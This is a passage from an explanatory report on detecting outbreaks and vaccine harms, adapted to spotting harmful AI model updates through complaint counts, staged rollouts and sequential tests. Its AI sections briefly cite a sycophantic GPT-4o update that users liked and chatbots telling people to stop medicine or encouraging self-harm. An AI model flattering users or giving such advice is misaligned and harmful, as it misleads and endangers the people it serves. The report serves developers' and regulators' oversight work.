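They found records for 13 of the 15 patients. Four had arrived on later days, and two had come mainly because of an irregular heartbeat or fainting. The other seven had complaints that should have counted, but the hospital had recorded the ambulance service's descriptions, such as "sick" or "multiple casualty incident", instead of what the patients had said. As a result, the cluster added nothing to the count, though it had looked large enough to detect.

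An AI developer could lose reports in the same way if an administrator at a large company files a single "assistant not working" ticket on behalf of 200 employees.

### The school outbreak

Balter and colleagues studied one missed outbreak in more detail. About 150 children at a grade school fell ill with what was probably norovirus, and 65 of them went to the same emergency room. A doctor there called the health department that day. The hospital was not part of the surveillance system, so the researchers later obtained its data and ran the system's usual daily searches on it.

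The system would have raised an alert on the first day, when the school's zip code had six visits for diarrhea compared with an expected 0.2. But staff would probably not have investigated, because six extra cases was an ordinary number for an alert. The cluster ranked 25th among the 138 spatial alerts by number of extra cases. A search by hospital found a weaker cluster, and there was no alert the next day.

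The routine searches were poorly suited to this outbreak. They included all ages, although nearly all the patients were children, and they counted diarrhea and vomiting separately, which split the cases into two smaller clusters. The researchers got a stronger series of alerts when they searched only ages 5 to 17.

| Search | First day: actual / expected | Second day: actual / expected |
|---|---|---|
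| Diarrhea, all ages, by zip code (routine) | 6 / 0.2 | No alert |
| Diarrhea, ages 5–17, by hospital | 7 / 1 | 9 / 2 |
| Diarrhea, ages 5–17, by zip code | 8 / 1 | 9 / 2 |
| Vomiting, ages 5–17, by zip code | None reported | 13 / 4 |

The department could have run such searches routinely. The researchers simulated this with four age groups and three categories (diarrhea, vomiting, and both together) and got 296 more alerts a year. The department had been getting about 86 a year for stomach illness, so the total would have more than quadrupled.

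The researchers also knew which age group to look at because they already knew about the outbreak. After a missed regression, an engineer can nearly always find a way to divide the complaints that would have revealed it. Before running that search daily, the engineer should test it on past data and count how many other alerts it would have raised.

The doctor's call would have come first even with the best search, because the department did not receive the day's data until the next morning.

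### Why most alerts are false

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real events are rare. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 series of complaints every day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That gives ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there are six real regressions a year and the detector catches all of them, the positive predictive value is

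6 / (6 + 3,650) = 0.16%

or about one real alert in 600. This counts each regression as one alert, although a large one might raise several.

A higher threshold helps a great deal but makes the detector miss more regressions. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers of regressions caught.

| Chance of a false alarm per series per day | False alarms a year | Regressions caught, out of 6 | Positive predictive value |
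|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,650 | 6 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 365 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 37 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 4 | 3 | 45% |

Testing fewer series also reduces false alarms. With 20 series and a 0.1% daily chance of a false alarm in each, there would be about seven a year. However, the developer would have to rely on broad categories and could miss smaller faults.

The same problem arises when many organizations each run one detector. In *Syndromic Surveillance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), public health researcher Michael Stoto gives the example of about 3,000 US counties. If each county had a system that gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, there would be about three false alarms a day nationwide.

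Published predictive values are a poor guide to what a developer should expect. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* combines results from several systems and estimates that 36% of alerts were true, but the individual figures run from about 6% to 95%. The average means little because the systems did not all measure the same thing. One of the highest figures comes from Yemen, where an alert could count as true without an outbreak. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports only five outbreaks from 126,555 alerts there in 2017.

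The number of real events matters as much as the quality of the detector. ByteDance's SkyNet reached 93% partly because the company's apps had thousands of small faults to find.

### How agencies decide which alerts to pursue

England's health agency has a formal process for sorting its alerts, and *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (2019) includes enough data to follow them through it. First, an analyst scores each alert from 0 to 3 on four questions:

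- How large is the excess?
- Has the alert occurred before in recent days?
- Do other data sources, such as telephone advice lines and family doctors, show the same rise?
- Does it go against the national trend?

If the total is high enough, a senior epidemiologist usually reviews the alert and considers whether the rise is unusual for the season, whether it is concentrated in one place or age group, and whether patients are more severely ill than usual. The possible outcomes are to do nothing, keep watching, or warn public health colleagues.

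| Stage, August 2013 to October 2015 | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical alerts | 67,505 | 100% |
| Scored by a senior epidemiologist | About 570 | 0.8% |
| Kept under watch | 380 | 0.6% |
| Led to a warning | 62 | 0.1% |

The agency narrowed nearly 100 alerts a day to about five senior reviews a week and two or three warnings a month. Nobody knows how many of the dismissed alerts were real. Staff left the decision blank for almost 67,000 of them, and the researchers assumed that a blank meant no action.

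The researchers also trained several programs to predict the staff's decisions. The one they recommended picked out 864 alerts, including 365 of the 442 that staff had watched or warned about. The program would save less labor than this might imply, because people had already done much of the sorting. Its inputs included the analyst's scores and whether the analyst had called in an epidemiologist. It also identified only 32 of the 62 warnings as warnings, a poor result on the most important distinction.

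Smaller departments have simpler routines. Terry, Ostrowsky and Huang, in *Should We Be Worried?*, describe 59 alerts over nine months in Westchester County, just north of New York City, where the health department used C1, C2 and C3. A doctor and an epidemiologist spent about 15 minutes reading the list of complaints behind each one, and the department then made further inquiries about more than half of the alerts.

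Some of the complaints did not belong in the count. The program had classified "attempted suicide" as a fever because it contains "temp", and "gunshot" because it contains "hot". A few such mistakes could cause an alert, since some syndromes required only three complaints. The lists also included 12 patients whose recorded complaint was meningitis or encephalitis, both serious brain infections, but all 12 had something else.

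The investigations found nothing that the county would otherwise have missed, but they took little time. Nine staff members spent a total of about three hours a week on them.

*Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* (Rivera, Li and colleagues, 2017) followed 15 local health agencies in Ontario that received 1,969 alerts for respiratory illness between October 2013 and February 2015. None of the alerts led an agency to detect an outbreak. The most common response, recorded for a third of the alerts, was "watchful waiting", which meant checking again the next day. Many staff said they would not take an alert seriously until it was repeated.

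Waiting for a second alert in a row filters out most false alarms but delays detection. If false alarms have a 1% chance each day and the days are independent, the chance of two in a row is only 0.01%. The developer with 1,000 series would get one such pair every ten days instead of ten false alarms a day. If a real regression pushed the count over the threshold on 60% of days, the first alert would come after 1.7 days on average, and the second of two in a row after 4.4 days.

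The method would have worked well on New York's spatial alerts for fever and respiratory illness, none of which lasted more than a day in the same place during the first year. But it would also have dismissed the school outbreak, because the routine searches raised no alert on the second day.

Hoping that a standard procedure would help, Rivera and colleagues randomly assigned nine of the agencies to use a common detector and a checklist, while the other six carried on as before. In the first year, the agencies with the checklist took some action on 18% of alerts, compared with 82% for the others. In the second year, the agencies with the checklist acted on 58% and the others on 38%. The researchers could not explain the change, although an ice storm had disrupted the first winter. Because neither group detected an outbreak, we cannot tell which made better decisions.

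### Alert fatigue

People who receive many useless alerts may stop paying attention to the useful ones. There is little direct evidence of this among outbreak investigators, but *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) measured something similar among the doctors, pharmacists and other clinicians who receive health departments' messages.

The researchers sent messages about real health events to clinicians in and around Seattle, then telephoned them five to ten days later and asked what they remembered. The odds of recalling the study's message were 41% lower for each additional message a week that clinicians received from the local health department. If 75% of clinicians would otherwise have remembered it, one more message a week would reduce this to about 64%. The researchers did not control how many other messages people received, so differences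 between the people or the messages may explain part of this result. The study also measured whether clinicians remembered messages, which is different from whether people ignore alerts that it is their job to investigate.

Even five false alarms a month may be more than a health department is willing to accept. Another system searched 911 calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. According to *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination*, it raised 85 alarms in about 17 months, all of them false. The health officials who received them considered this too many, and the designers added another filter.

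The other evidence comes from clinical alarms, which warn hospital staff about individual patients:

- *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and reports that staff silence them, ignore them or respond slowly.
- Baseman and colleagues cite research in which doctors overrode more than 90% of warnings about drug safety without looking at them.
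- *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and in some hospitals staff deliberately turned the alarms off.

These percentages do not apply directly to a team that reads a list of alerts each morning, because a bedside alarm interrupts someone doing another task and may sound many times in a shift. Timing seems to matter in itself. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another reason.

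Ignoring alerts can also be reasonable. An engineer who stops reading them after learning that only one in 600 is real has judged the evidence correctly. Telling the engineer to be more careful will not solve the problem unless the alerts become more reliable.

### The dispute over whether the systems are worthwhile

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent heavily on syndromic surveillance, hoping to detect a biological attack early. By 2007, Congress had given $230 million to BioSense, the CDC's national system. CIDRAP News' *Syndromic surveillance* (2007) reports that two prominent public health experts, Tara O'Toole and Nicole Lurie, had advised the Senate to stop funding BioSense until it resolved basic problems with sharing information.

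Many of the skeptics had run syndromic surveillance systems themselves. Marci Layton, an assistant commissioner in New York's health department, said her staff had wasted time on meaningless alerts while other work waited. She compared syndromic surveillance to a smoke alarm, which is of little use unless the city also pays for firefighters and trucks. Heffernan and colleagues, who helped build the New York system, wrote that most health departments should concentrate on hiring well-trained professionals.

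The skeptics' argument is partly about speed, because a department can seldom act on an alert until it has identified the disease. In February 2004, New York had a citywide alert with 1,803 visits for vomiting, about 300 more than expected. The department sent 20 sample kits to clinics, and ten children's samples came back, many of them unusable. The results, which pointed to norovirus, arrived on March 24, more than five weeks after the alert. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested the same cause. A few more laboratory tests ordered by ordinary doctors might have helped more than a better detector.

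Alerts from a distant computer can be even harder to use. Eban's *Biosense or Biononsense* describes an alert about possible smallpox that BioSense sent to New Jersey two days before Thanksgiving in 2004. The alert did not include the source of its data or the reason it was triggered, and state officials could not reach anyone at the CDC's intelligence center.

Stoto adds that only a narrow range of outbreaks may be large enough for a detector to find but not so large that everyone notices them anyway. New York's results fit this description fairly well.

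Defenders mostly accept that the systems are poor at finding local outbreaks but argue that they have other uses. *Syndromic surveillance* (Smith, Elliot and colleagues, 2019) draws on two decades of experience in England, where the systems have tracked flu, heatwaves and air pollution, and measured the fall in stomach illness after the introduction of a rotavirus vaccine. According to CIDRAP News, the health department in Las Vegas recognized the start of one flu season two weeks earlier than usual, which gave it time to send test kits to doctors and encourage vaccination.

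The systems can also reassure officials. During the 2012 Olympics in London, officials used daily reports to check that there was no sign of a major outbreak. In March 2003, soon after the world learned of SARS, New York had a fever alert in a mostly Asian neighborhood, with 23 visits when 7.4 were expected. According to Steiner-Sichel and colleagues, staff visited the hospital, read 16 medical records and tried to telephone 16 patients. They reached only five, all of whom were improving. They found no sign of SARS, and the alerts did not continue.

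A lack of alerts is more reassuring when the system is more sensitive. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an outbreak is under way. If the system would detect 90% of such outbreaks, the lack of an alert lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would detect only 10% of them, the chance is still about 9%. Officials in New York could therefore take some comfort from a lack of citywide alerts, but almost none about an outbreak in a single school.

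Smith and colleagues helped commission, run or use the English systems, so they are not neutral judges. They acknowledge that researchers have published little about which events the systems cannot detect, and that the field needs a better way to measure sensitivity. Evidence that tracking prevented illness is also scarce.

The evidence favors the skeptics on early detection of local outbreaks, but that does not make every system a waste of money. New York's was cheap for a city of eight million people, and the health department found the citywide information useful. The case against a large national program was much stronger, because it gave local officials alerts they could not interpret.

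### Investigating alerts about an AI model

An engineer investigating an alert can send the same request to the old and new versions of a model hundreds of times and compare the answers, whereas a health department may have to wait for a patient to return a sample. If the fault is easy to reproduce, the engineer may be able to confirm it in an afternoon. An AI developer can therefore accept a lower predictive value than a health department can, although intermittent faults like Claude's word-selection bug would still take much longer to confirm.

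The number of alerts still has to fit the time available to investigate them. Suppose a first look takes 15 minutes, as it did in Westchester, and one alert in ten needs a further four hours. Ten alerts a day would take about 45 hours a week, more than a full-time job for one person, while one a day would take less than five. Heffernan and colleagues concluded that choosing a threshold is as much an operational decision as a statistical one. A team with five hours a week and 1,000 series should start with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per series per day and adjust it after seeing how many alerts arrive.

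A developer should first rule out errors in the data, such as those caused by a changed feedback form or a misread phrase, since these are common and quick to check. The developer could then use a scoring system like England's to choose which alerts to investigate further. An alert could get more points if the rise began soon after a release, if it appeared in both support tickets and feedback messages, or if the complaints described serious harm. At first, the developer would have to guess how many points to give each factor.

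Stoto points out that if a hospital has 55 cases instead of 50, nobody can tell which five are the extra ones. Complaints about an AI model are hard to interpret for the same reason. An engineer who reads 55 complaints about forgotten instructions will find many real failures, but the model made such mistakes before the update too. One solution is to mix the new complaints with an equal number from a normal period, remove the dates, and ask someone to sort them by type of failure. The engineer can then start by investigating any type that is much more common among the new complaints.

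Teams should also record what they decided about every alert and why, including the alerts they dismissed. New York had written records for fewer than one in ten of its investigations, which limited what it could learn from the rest. After a year of complete records, a developer could calculate the predictive value of its own alerts and stop running searches that had never found anything. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts more thoroughly would help the team estimate how many real regressions it was dismissing.

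Finally, a developer needs a way for one well-informed person to raise an alarm without waiting for a statistical alert. In the school outbreak, that person was an emergency doctor. At an AI company, it might be a support agent who reads a disturbing conversation or a customer with careful records of how the model's behavior has changed. A credible report that a chatbot is telling people to stop taking their medicine deserves an immediate investigation, even if it is the only such report that day.

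## How soon a harmful update could be detected

A developer knows from its own records when an update shipped and which users received it. It can therefore start a test at release and compare these users' complaints with complaints from users who still have the old version.

Vaccine researchers have run tests from a known start date for about two decades, and software companies routinely compare groups of users. Their results come from medical records and automatic measurements rather than complaints, so the delays below for AI complaints were calculated rather than observed.

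### Testing from the day of release

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the CDC and several US health care organizations, links people's vaccinations to their later diagnoses. Since 2005, its researchers have checked new vaccines for side effects, usually every week, starting almost as soon as the vaccines come into use.

Checking every week raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the researcher runs it once, and each further look at the growing data increases it. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold to keep the total chance of a false alarm across all looks at 5%.

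The project's first sequential test required researchers to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that for one new vaccine, the test gave opposite results depending on whether the researchers looked for a 20% increase or a doubling. If they expected 100 cases and found 120, that would be some evidence for a 20% increase but strong evidence against a doubling, so a test for only a doubling would lead them to conclude that the vaccine is safe.

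The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If c cases have occurred since the start and μ were expected, then

score = c × log(c/μ) + μ − c

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. This is the same score as in the earlier example of a fast subset scan. Researchers recalculate it whenever new data arrive and raise an alert if it passes a critical value. If the expected number of cases reaches a limit chosen in advance, they stop and conclude that they have found no increase.

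Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated critical values for a 5% total chance of a false alarm. The values range from 2.9, if monitoring ends after one expected case, to 4.3, if it ends after 1,000. Kulldorff and Silva also found that requiring a minimum of three to six cases before an alert helps, because it prevents alerts based on one or two early cases and so allows a slightly lower critical value later.

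Their results apply to any count of independent events, so a developer could use them for a rare type of complaint. The table converts some of these results into days for a category that normally gets two reports a day. It assumes that the developer monitors each release for 25 days and requires at least three reports.

| Complaints after the update | Chance of an alert within 25 days | Average delay when there is an alert |
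|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the normal rate | 83% | 10 days |
| 2 times | Nearly 100% | 4 days |
| 3 times | Nearly 100% | 1.4 days |
| 4 times | Nearly 100% | 17 hours |
| 10 times | Nearly 100% | 4 hours |

A large rise can therefore be detected quickly even in a category with few reports. A developer could detect on the day of release a tenfold rise in reports of a chatbot encouraging self-harm, provided that users reported such incidents and the reports arrived promptly.

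### What vaccine monitoring detected, and when

The best-known success concerns a vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV), which combined two existing injections. Children in the Datalink began to receive it in early 2006. The test first raised an alert in the week of February 11, 2007, after 25,779 doses, according to Pediatric News (2008). By then, 59 seizures had occurred within six weeks of vaccination, compared with an expected 38. Those numbers give a score of about 5.0, higher than any of the critical values above.

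The alert came about a year after the first doses, although weekly monitoring of this vaccine began only in 2007. The researchers investigated for another year before reporting to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, which then dropped its preference for the combined injection. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, a later analysis with twice as many children, confirmed the problem and estimated the risk at one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Nearly all the extra seizures occurred seven to ten days after vaccination, so counting seizures over six weeks had made the increase look smaller than it was.

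Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report in *Active surveillance for adverse events* that the project's three years of monitoring five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms, produced ten alerts. All but the seizure alert turned out to be false. If each of these 25 to 35 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would explain only one or two. Yih and colleagues list several other causes, including inaccurate baselines, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. A sequential test controls the errors that come from checking the data repeatedly, but it cannot correct a wrong expected count.

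Other evaluations have applied the test to past data on known harms. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) covers five drugs with known side effects. The test detected the side effects of four of them, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alert for two control drugs.

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which insurance claims had reached South Korea's national database by the end of each month of the vaccination campaign. A monthly maxSPRT would have raised an alert about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, on September 30, 2021. The alert would have been based on 11 cases among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine. The Korean authorities recognized the link five and a half months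 later, on March 14, 2022. The test raised no alert for an intestinal condition that the vaccines were not thought to cause.

The real advantage might have been smaller, because doctors had heard about myocarditis from other countries and may have diagnosed it more readily. Jeong and colleagues also say that claims can take three to six months or more to become available for research.

Feedback about an AI model arrives far sooner than insurance claims do, so a developer should be able to detect problems in much less than a year. The developer can also analyze the data more often. Silva and Kulldorff, who compared frequent tests with occasional ones, recommend collecting data as often as possible and testing each time new data arrive.

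*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that most sequential tests assume the data from earlier checks will never change. If staff move last week's complaints to another category, or late support tickets add to last week's count, the false alarm rate may no longer be 5%.

### Comparing two groups at the same time

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the vaccine maker Pfizer, found that 14 of 18 recent vaccine studies took their expected counts from past years. Such baselines can be badly wrong. When Davis and others tried their system on an old whooping cough vaccine, the vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years. The correct result appeared only after the researchers adjusted for this trend.

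A developer can avoid most such problems with a staged rollout, in which a random fraction of users gets the update first. A news story, an outage or a redesigned feedback button will usually affect complaints from users both with and without the update, so a difference between the two groups is much better evidence that the update is responsible.

A comparison group could also settle some disputes about whether a model has become worse. OpenAI's Codex team found that people had started using the tool for longer sessions. If that was why complaints rose, they would also have risen in a randomly chosen group of users who kept the old version.

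Users have to be assigned to the new model at random. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to get a vaccine tend to be at higher risk than later recipients. One shingles vaccine appeared at first to increase the risk of a nerve disorder fivefold, but the increase did not last. Likewise, the first people to install a new version of an app may be heavier users who complain more. Even with random assignment, people who know they have a new model may look harder for faults.

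Comparison groups can also mislead by chance. In January 2023, US health agencies said they were investigating a possible link between an updated COVID-19 vaccine and strokes in older people. The alert came from comparing people in the first three weeks after vaccination with others vaccinated slightly earlier. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and that no other monitoring system found it. The comparison group may have had unusually few strokes, which would have made a normal rate look high.

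### Netflix's release tests

Netflix tests new versions of its app with canary tests, which give the new version to a small random group while another group keeps the existing one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the company's developers used to check results repeatedly with statistical tests designed to be run only once. To show the effect of repeated checking, the researchers simulated 100 comparisons between identical groups and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of the comparisons. The researchers' sequential test gave none.

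They then used the sequential test on real releases. In one, films took slightly longer to start after a viewer pressed play, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented films from starting on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

Lindon and colleagues compared all the start times in each group because an average can hide a serious problem. If a few viewers wait much longer and the rest wait slightly less, the average may not change. An AI update could similarly leave the average rating unchanged while producing a few more terrible conversations. The method also ends the test and approves the release when the data show that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

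Netflix gets quick results because its software automatically reports each film start. Complaints are much rarer, and Lindon and colleagues warn that their method is less reliable for events that arrive slowly, since usage may change during a long test. They suggest instead comparing each group's share of the events, which remains valid when the total rises and falls.

For complaints, such a test could work like a series of coin tosses. Suppose half of all users get an update. If it is harmless, the next complaint is equally likely to come from either half. If it raises complaints by 10%, about 52.4% will come from the updated half. The developer starts with an evidence score of 1 and changes it after each complaint:

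- If the complaint came from the updated half, multiply the score by 0.524/0.5, or 1.048.
- If it came from the other half, multiply the score by 0.476/0.5, or 0.952.

When the update is harmless, the two multipliers average 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks it. When the update is harmful, the score grows slightly with each complaint on average, and it takes about 2,600 complaints to reach 20 and about 6,100 to reach 1,000. Netflix may collect that many events in seconds, but a complaint category with 1,000 reports a day would need several days.

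### An estimate for an AI product

The estimate that follows uses the delay rule from the section on detectors, in which the average delay is the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by the information in each day's count. It depends on these assumptions:

- A complaint category normally gets 1,000 reports a day.
- A harmful update adds 100 a day when everyone has it. The extra reports start at once and continue.
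- The developer accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days for this category. With 100 such categories, there would be one every ten days.
- The developer knows the normal rate and the size of the rise it is looking for.
- News, outages and other shared influences make the daily total vary by about 15%. The variance is then 25 times the mean.
- Those influences affect users with and without the update equally, and each day's variation is independent of the last.

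The fifth assumption matters most, and nobody has published a figure for complaints about AI. The ratio grows with the size of the count, so 25 is less extreme than it sounds beside the ratio of four used earlier for some health data. A 15% daily swing produces a ratio of about four in a category with 125 reports a day and about 25 in one with 1,000.

For a small rise, the information per day is approximately

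(extra reports per day)² / (2 × variance)

If reports were independent, the variance would be 1,000 and the information would be 100² / 2,000 = 5. The delay would then be the natural log of 1,000, which is 6.9, divided by 5, or 1.4 days. With a variance of 25,000, the information falls to 0.2 and the delay rises to about 35 days.

If the developer gives the update to half of its users and subtracts the other half's reports from theirs, the update adds only 50 reports a day, but the variation shared by both halves cancels out, leaving a variance of about 1,000. The information is 50² / 2,000 = 1.25, and the delay is 5.5 days. With a 5% rollout, the updated group normally sends 50 reports a day and the update adds only five, so the delay is 29 days.

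The last column of the table shows what the developer gains by starting a new test with each release. If it releases an update every 50 days and allows each test a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will still get about one false alarm in 1,000 days, but the evidence has to reach only log 20, or 3.0, instead of 6.9.

| Method | Extra reports a day | Delay if the change could come on any day | Delay if the test starts at release |
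|---|---|---|---|
| All users, independent reports | 100 | 1.4 days | 0.6 days |
| All users, with 15% daily swings | 100 | 35 days | 15 days |
| Half of users against the other half | 50 | 5.5 days | 2.4 days |
| 5% of users against the rest | 5 | 29 days | 13 days |

The delay rule somewhat overestimates the delay when the daily information is small. A well-tuned CUSUM would take about 22 days where the rule gives 35, and about 19 where it gives 29. The gain in the last column also shrinks if the developer changes prompts and settings every few days, because each change needs its own test and its own share of the false alarms.

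A 5% rollout takes much longer to reveal a fault than an even split, but it exposes fewer people. Suppose the product has a million daily users. With a 5% rollout, 50,000 people would use the faulty version each day for 29 days, or about 1.5 million days of use. With an even split, 500,000 people would use it each day for 5.5 days, or about 2.8 million days of use. If everyone got the update at once, the total would be 35 million.

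A small rollout offers this protection only if the developer waits for the result. After the 2026 problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised "soak periods" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, so that the change runs for a while before wider release. In this example, an ordinary one-time test with a 5% false alarm rate would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the fault after three days of a 5% rollout.

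The developer could increase the share of users who get the update in steps and combine the evidence from each step. With three days at 5%, three at 25% and the rest at 50%, detection would take about nine days on average, with 2.3 million days of use of the new version. The developer could also keep 5% of users on the old version after releasing the update to everyone else. Detection would then take 29 days too, because the smaller group again limits the evidence, but nearly everyone would be exposed in the meantime.

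### How many reports to expect

Published feedback rates suggest that a large chatbot could realistically receive 1,000 reports a day. When members of the public gave an answer from Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 a thumbs-down, the chatbot asked them to choose a reason from a menu. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that, across two versions, users marked 1.1% to 1.25% of answers as nonsensical or incorrect and 0.04% to 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. At those rates, a chatbot would receive 1,000 reports of nonsensical or incorrect answers a day if it gave fewer than 100,000 answers, but it would have to give between 600,000 and 2.5 million to receive 1,000 reports of rude or inappropriate ones.

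Figures were similar in a larger collection of public conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of messages and marked 0.1% as inappropriate. Only 31% of users gave any rating.

People who try a research chatbot may be unusually willing to rate it. The Google developers studied by Nam and colleagues rated only 0.6% of exchanges, and 2% of their conversations contained a rating. At that rate, if one rating in 20 were a complaint of the relevant kind, collecting 1,000 such complaints a day would require about 3.3 million daily exchanges. That is a lot for a specialized product but little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

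Developers could get many more reports by looking in the conversations themselves for feedback such as "that's not what I asked". *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automated search of two public collections of chatbot conversations. The search found feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in one collection, and in 485 of the first 1,000 in the other. Developers would need a reliable classifier to use this source, and some of the feedback is praise.

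### Which regressions would be detectable

The next table shows the average delay before detection for different numbers of reports and shares of users affected by a fault. It assumes that affected users complain twice as often as before, so a fault affecting 10% of users raises complaints by 10%. The other assumptions are the same, including one false alarm in 1,000 days and 15% daily swings. "Never" means an average delay of more than 73 days, the average time between major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. By then another update would probably have replaced the faulty one.

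| Users affected | Method | 10 reports a day | 100 a day | 1,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before and after | 2 days | Within a day | Within a day | Within a day |
| All | Two halves | 8 days | Within a day | Within a day | Within a day |
| All | 5% rollout | 38 days | 4 days | Within a day | Within a day |
| 10% | Before and after | Never | 47 days | 35 days | 33 days |
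| 10% | Two halves | Never | 55 days | 5.5 days | Within a day |
| 10% | 5% rollout | Never | Never | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1% | Before and after | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 1% | Two halves | Never | Never | Never | 55 days |
| 1% | 5% rollout | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Collecting more reports hardly helps a developer who only compares the days before and after a release. For a fault that affects 10% of users, going from 1,000 reports a day to 10,000 shortens the delay in detecting it from 35 days to 33, because a news story that raises the count by 15% does so however large the count is. If only half of users get the update and the developer compares the two halves, the same increase in reports shortens the delay from 5.5 days to about 13 hours. A developer who plans to encourage more feedback should therefore also set up a comparison group.

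A comparison group is less useful when there are few reports, because splitting the users halves the number of extra reports. At 100 reports a day, removing the swings shared by both groups does not quite make up for this loss, so comparing reports before and after the update is slightly faster.

Faults that affect 1% of users are nearly undetectable in the table only because those users are assumed to complain twice as often. If they complained 11 times as often, total complaints would rise by 10% and the delays would match those in the 10% rows. A rare fault can therefore be as easy to detect as a common one if it makes the affected users complain much more often.

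Knowing which users have the fault helps even more. In Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, about 0.8% of requests for one model initially went to the wrong servers. Suppose that the same share of users was affected and, again, that they complained ten times as often as everyone else. In a category with 1,000 reports a day, total complaints would rise by 72, and a before-and-after comparison would take 67 days to detect the change. If each complaint included which server produced the answer, the developer could count complaints from the affected 0.8% separately. These would rise from eight a day to 80, enough for an alert in less than two hours. In practice the developer would have to search many groups of servers, which requires a higher alert threshold, but the alert would probably still come on the first day.

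These calculations all assume that users complain more when a model gets worse. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so a larger or longer test would only have made the favorable result more certain.

### What outside researchers and regulators lack

Outside researchers may not know when a model was updated. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little about what had changed. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. An announced date would let researchers start a test at release, but in a staged rollout they would also need to know what share of users had the update each day.

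Outsiders also cannot assign users to groups, and they usually do not know which version a complaint is about, so they can only compare public posts from before and after an update. Suppose they can find one in 20 of the complaints in the main example, which is 50 posts a day before the update and 55 after. With daily swings of 15%, the delay would be about two months. Public posts probably vary more than that, since people repeat what they have read. With daily swings of 50%, the delay would be about a year.

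Complaints about a rival chatbot could serve as a rough comparison group. They would help remove the effect of general news about AI, but not the effect of news about one company.

Medical regulators have faced the same difficulty with the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which accepts reports from anyone, as the AI system proposed by Dai and colleagues would. Davis explains that it can rarely show whether a vaccine caused a problem because many cases go unreported, some diagnoses are unconfirmed, and there is no count of people vaccinated and no unbiased comparison group. The system can still provide an early warning. In 1999 it received reports linking a new rotavirus vaccine to a dangerous bowel obstruction, and formal studies then confirmed the link. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine by the time the manufacturer withdrew it.

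The Vaccine Safety Datalink provided information that those reports lacked. In 2005, a small number of people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, after receiving a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink's researchers already had weekly data on the vaccine and found no increase in the disease, either then or in the following weeks. Their findings reassured federal agencies, and vaccination continued while larger studies were planned.

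A regulator could ask AI developers for similar data without collecting private conversations. In the Datalink, each health care organization keeps its patients' records behind its own firewall. A coordinating center sends out a program, and the organizations run it and return a small table of weekly counts. For an AI product, the table could list the number of users on each version, the number of complaints in each category, and the date of every update. The regulator could then run its own sequential tests and compare versions. It would also need to know about changes to the feedback form and the complaint classifier, because the developer controls both and changing either could alter the counts.

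## Harms that users do not report, and active tests that can find them

Some harmful changes to a model produce no extra complaints, because users enjoy them, cannot see what is wrong, or are in no state to report it. A better detector or a longer wait would not help in these cases, so a developer has to look for the changes in other ways.

### Harms that users enjoy

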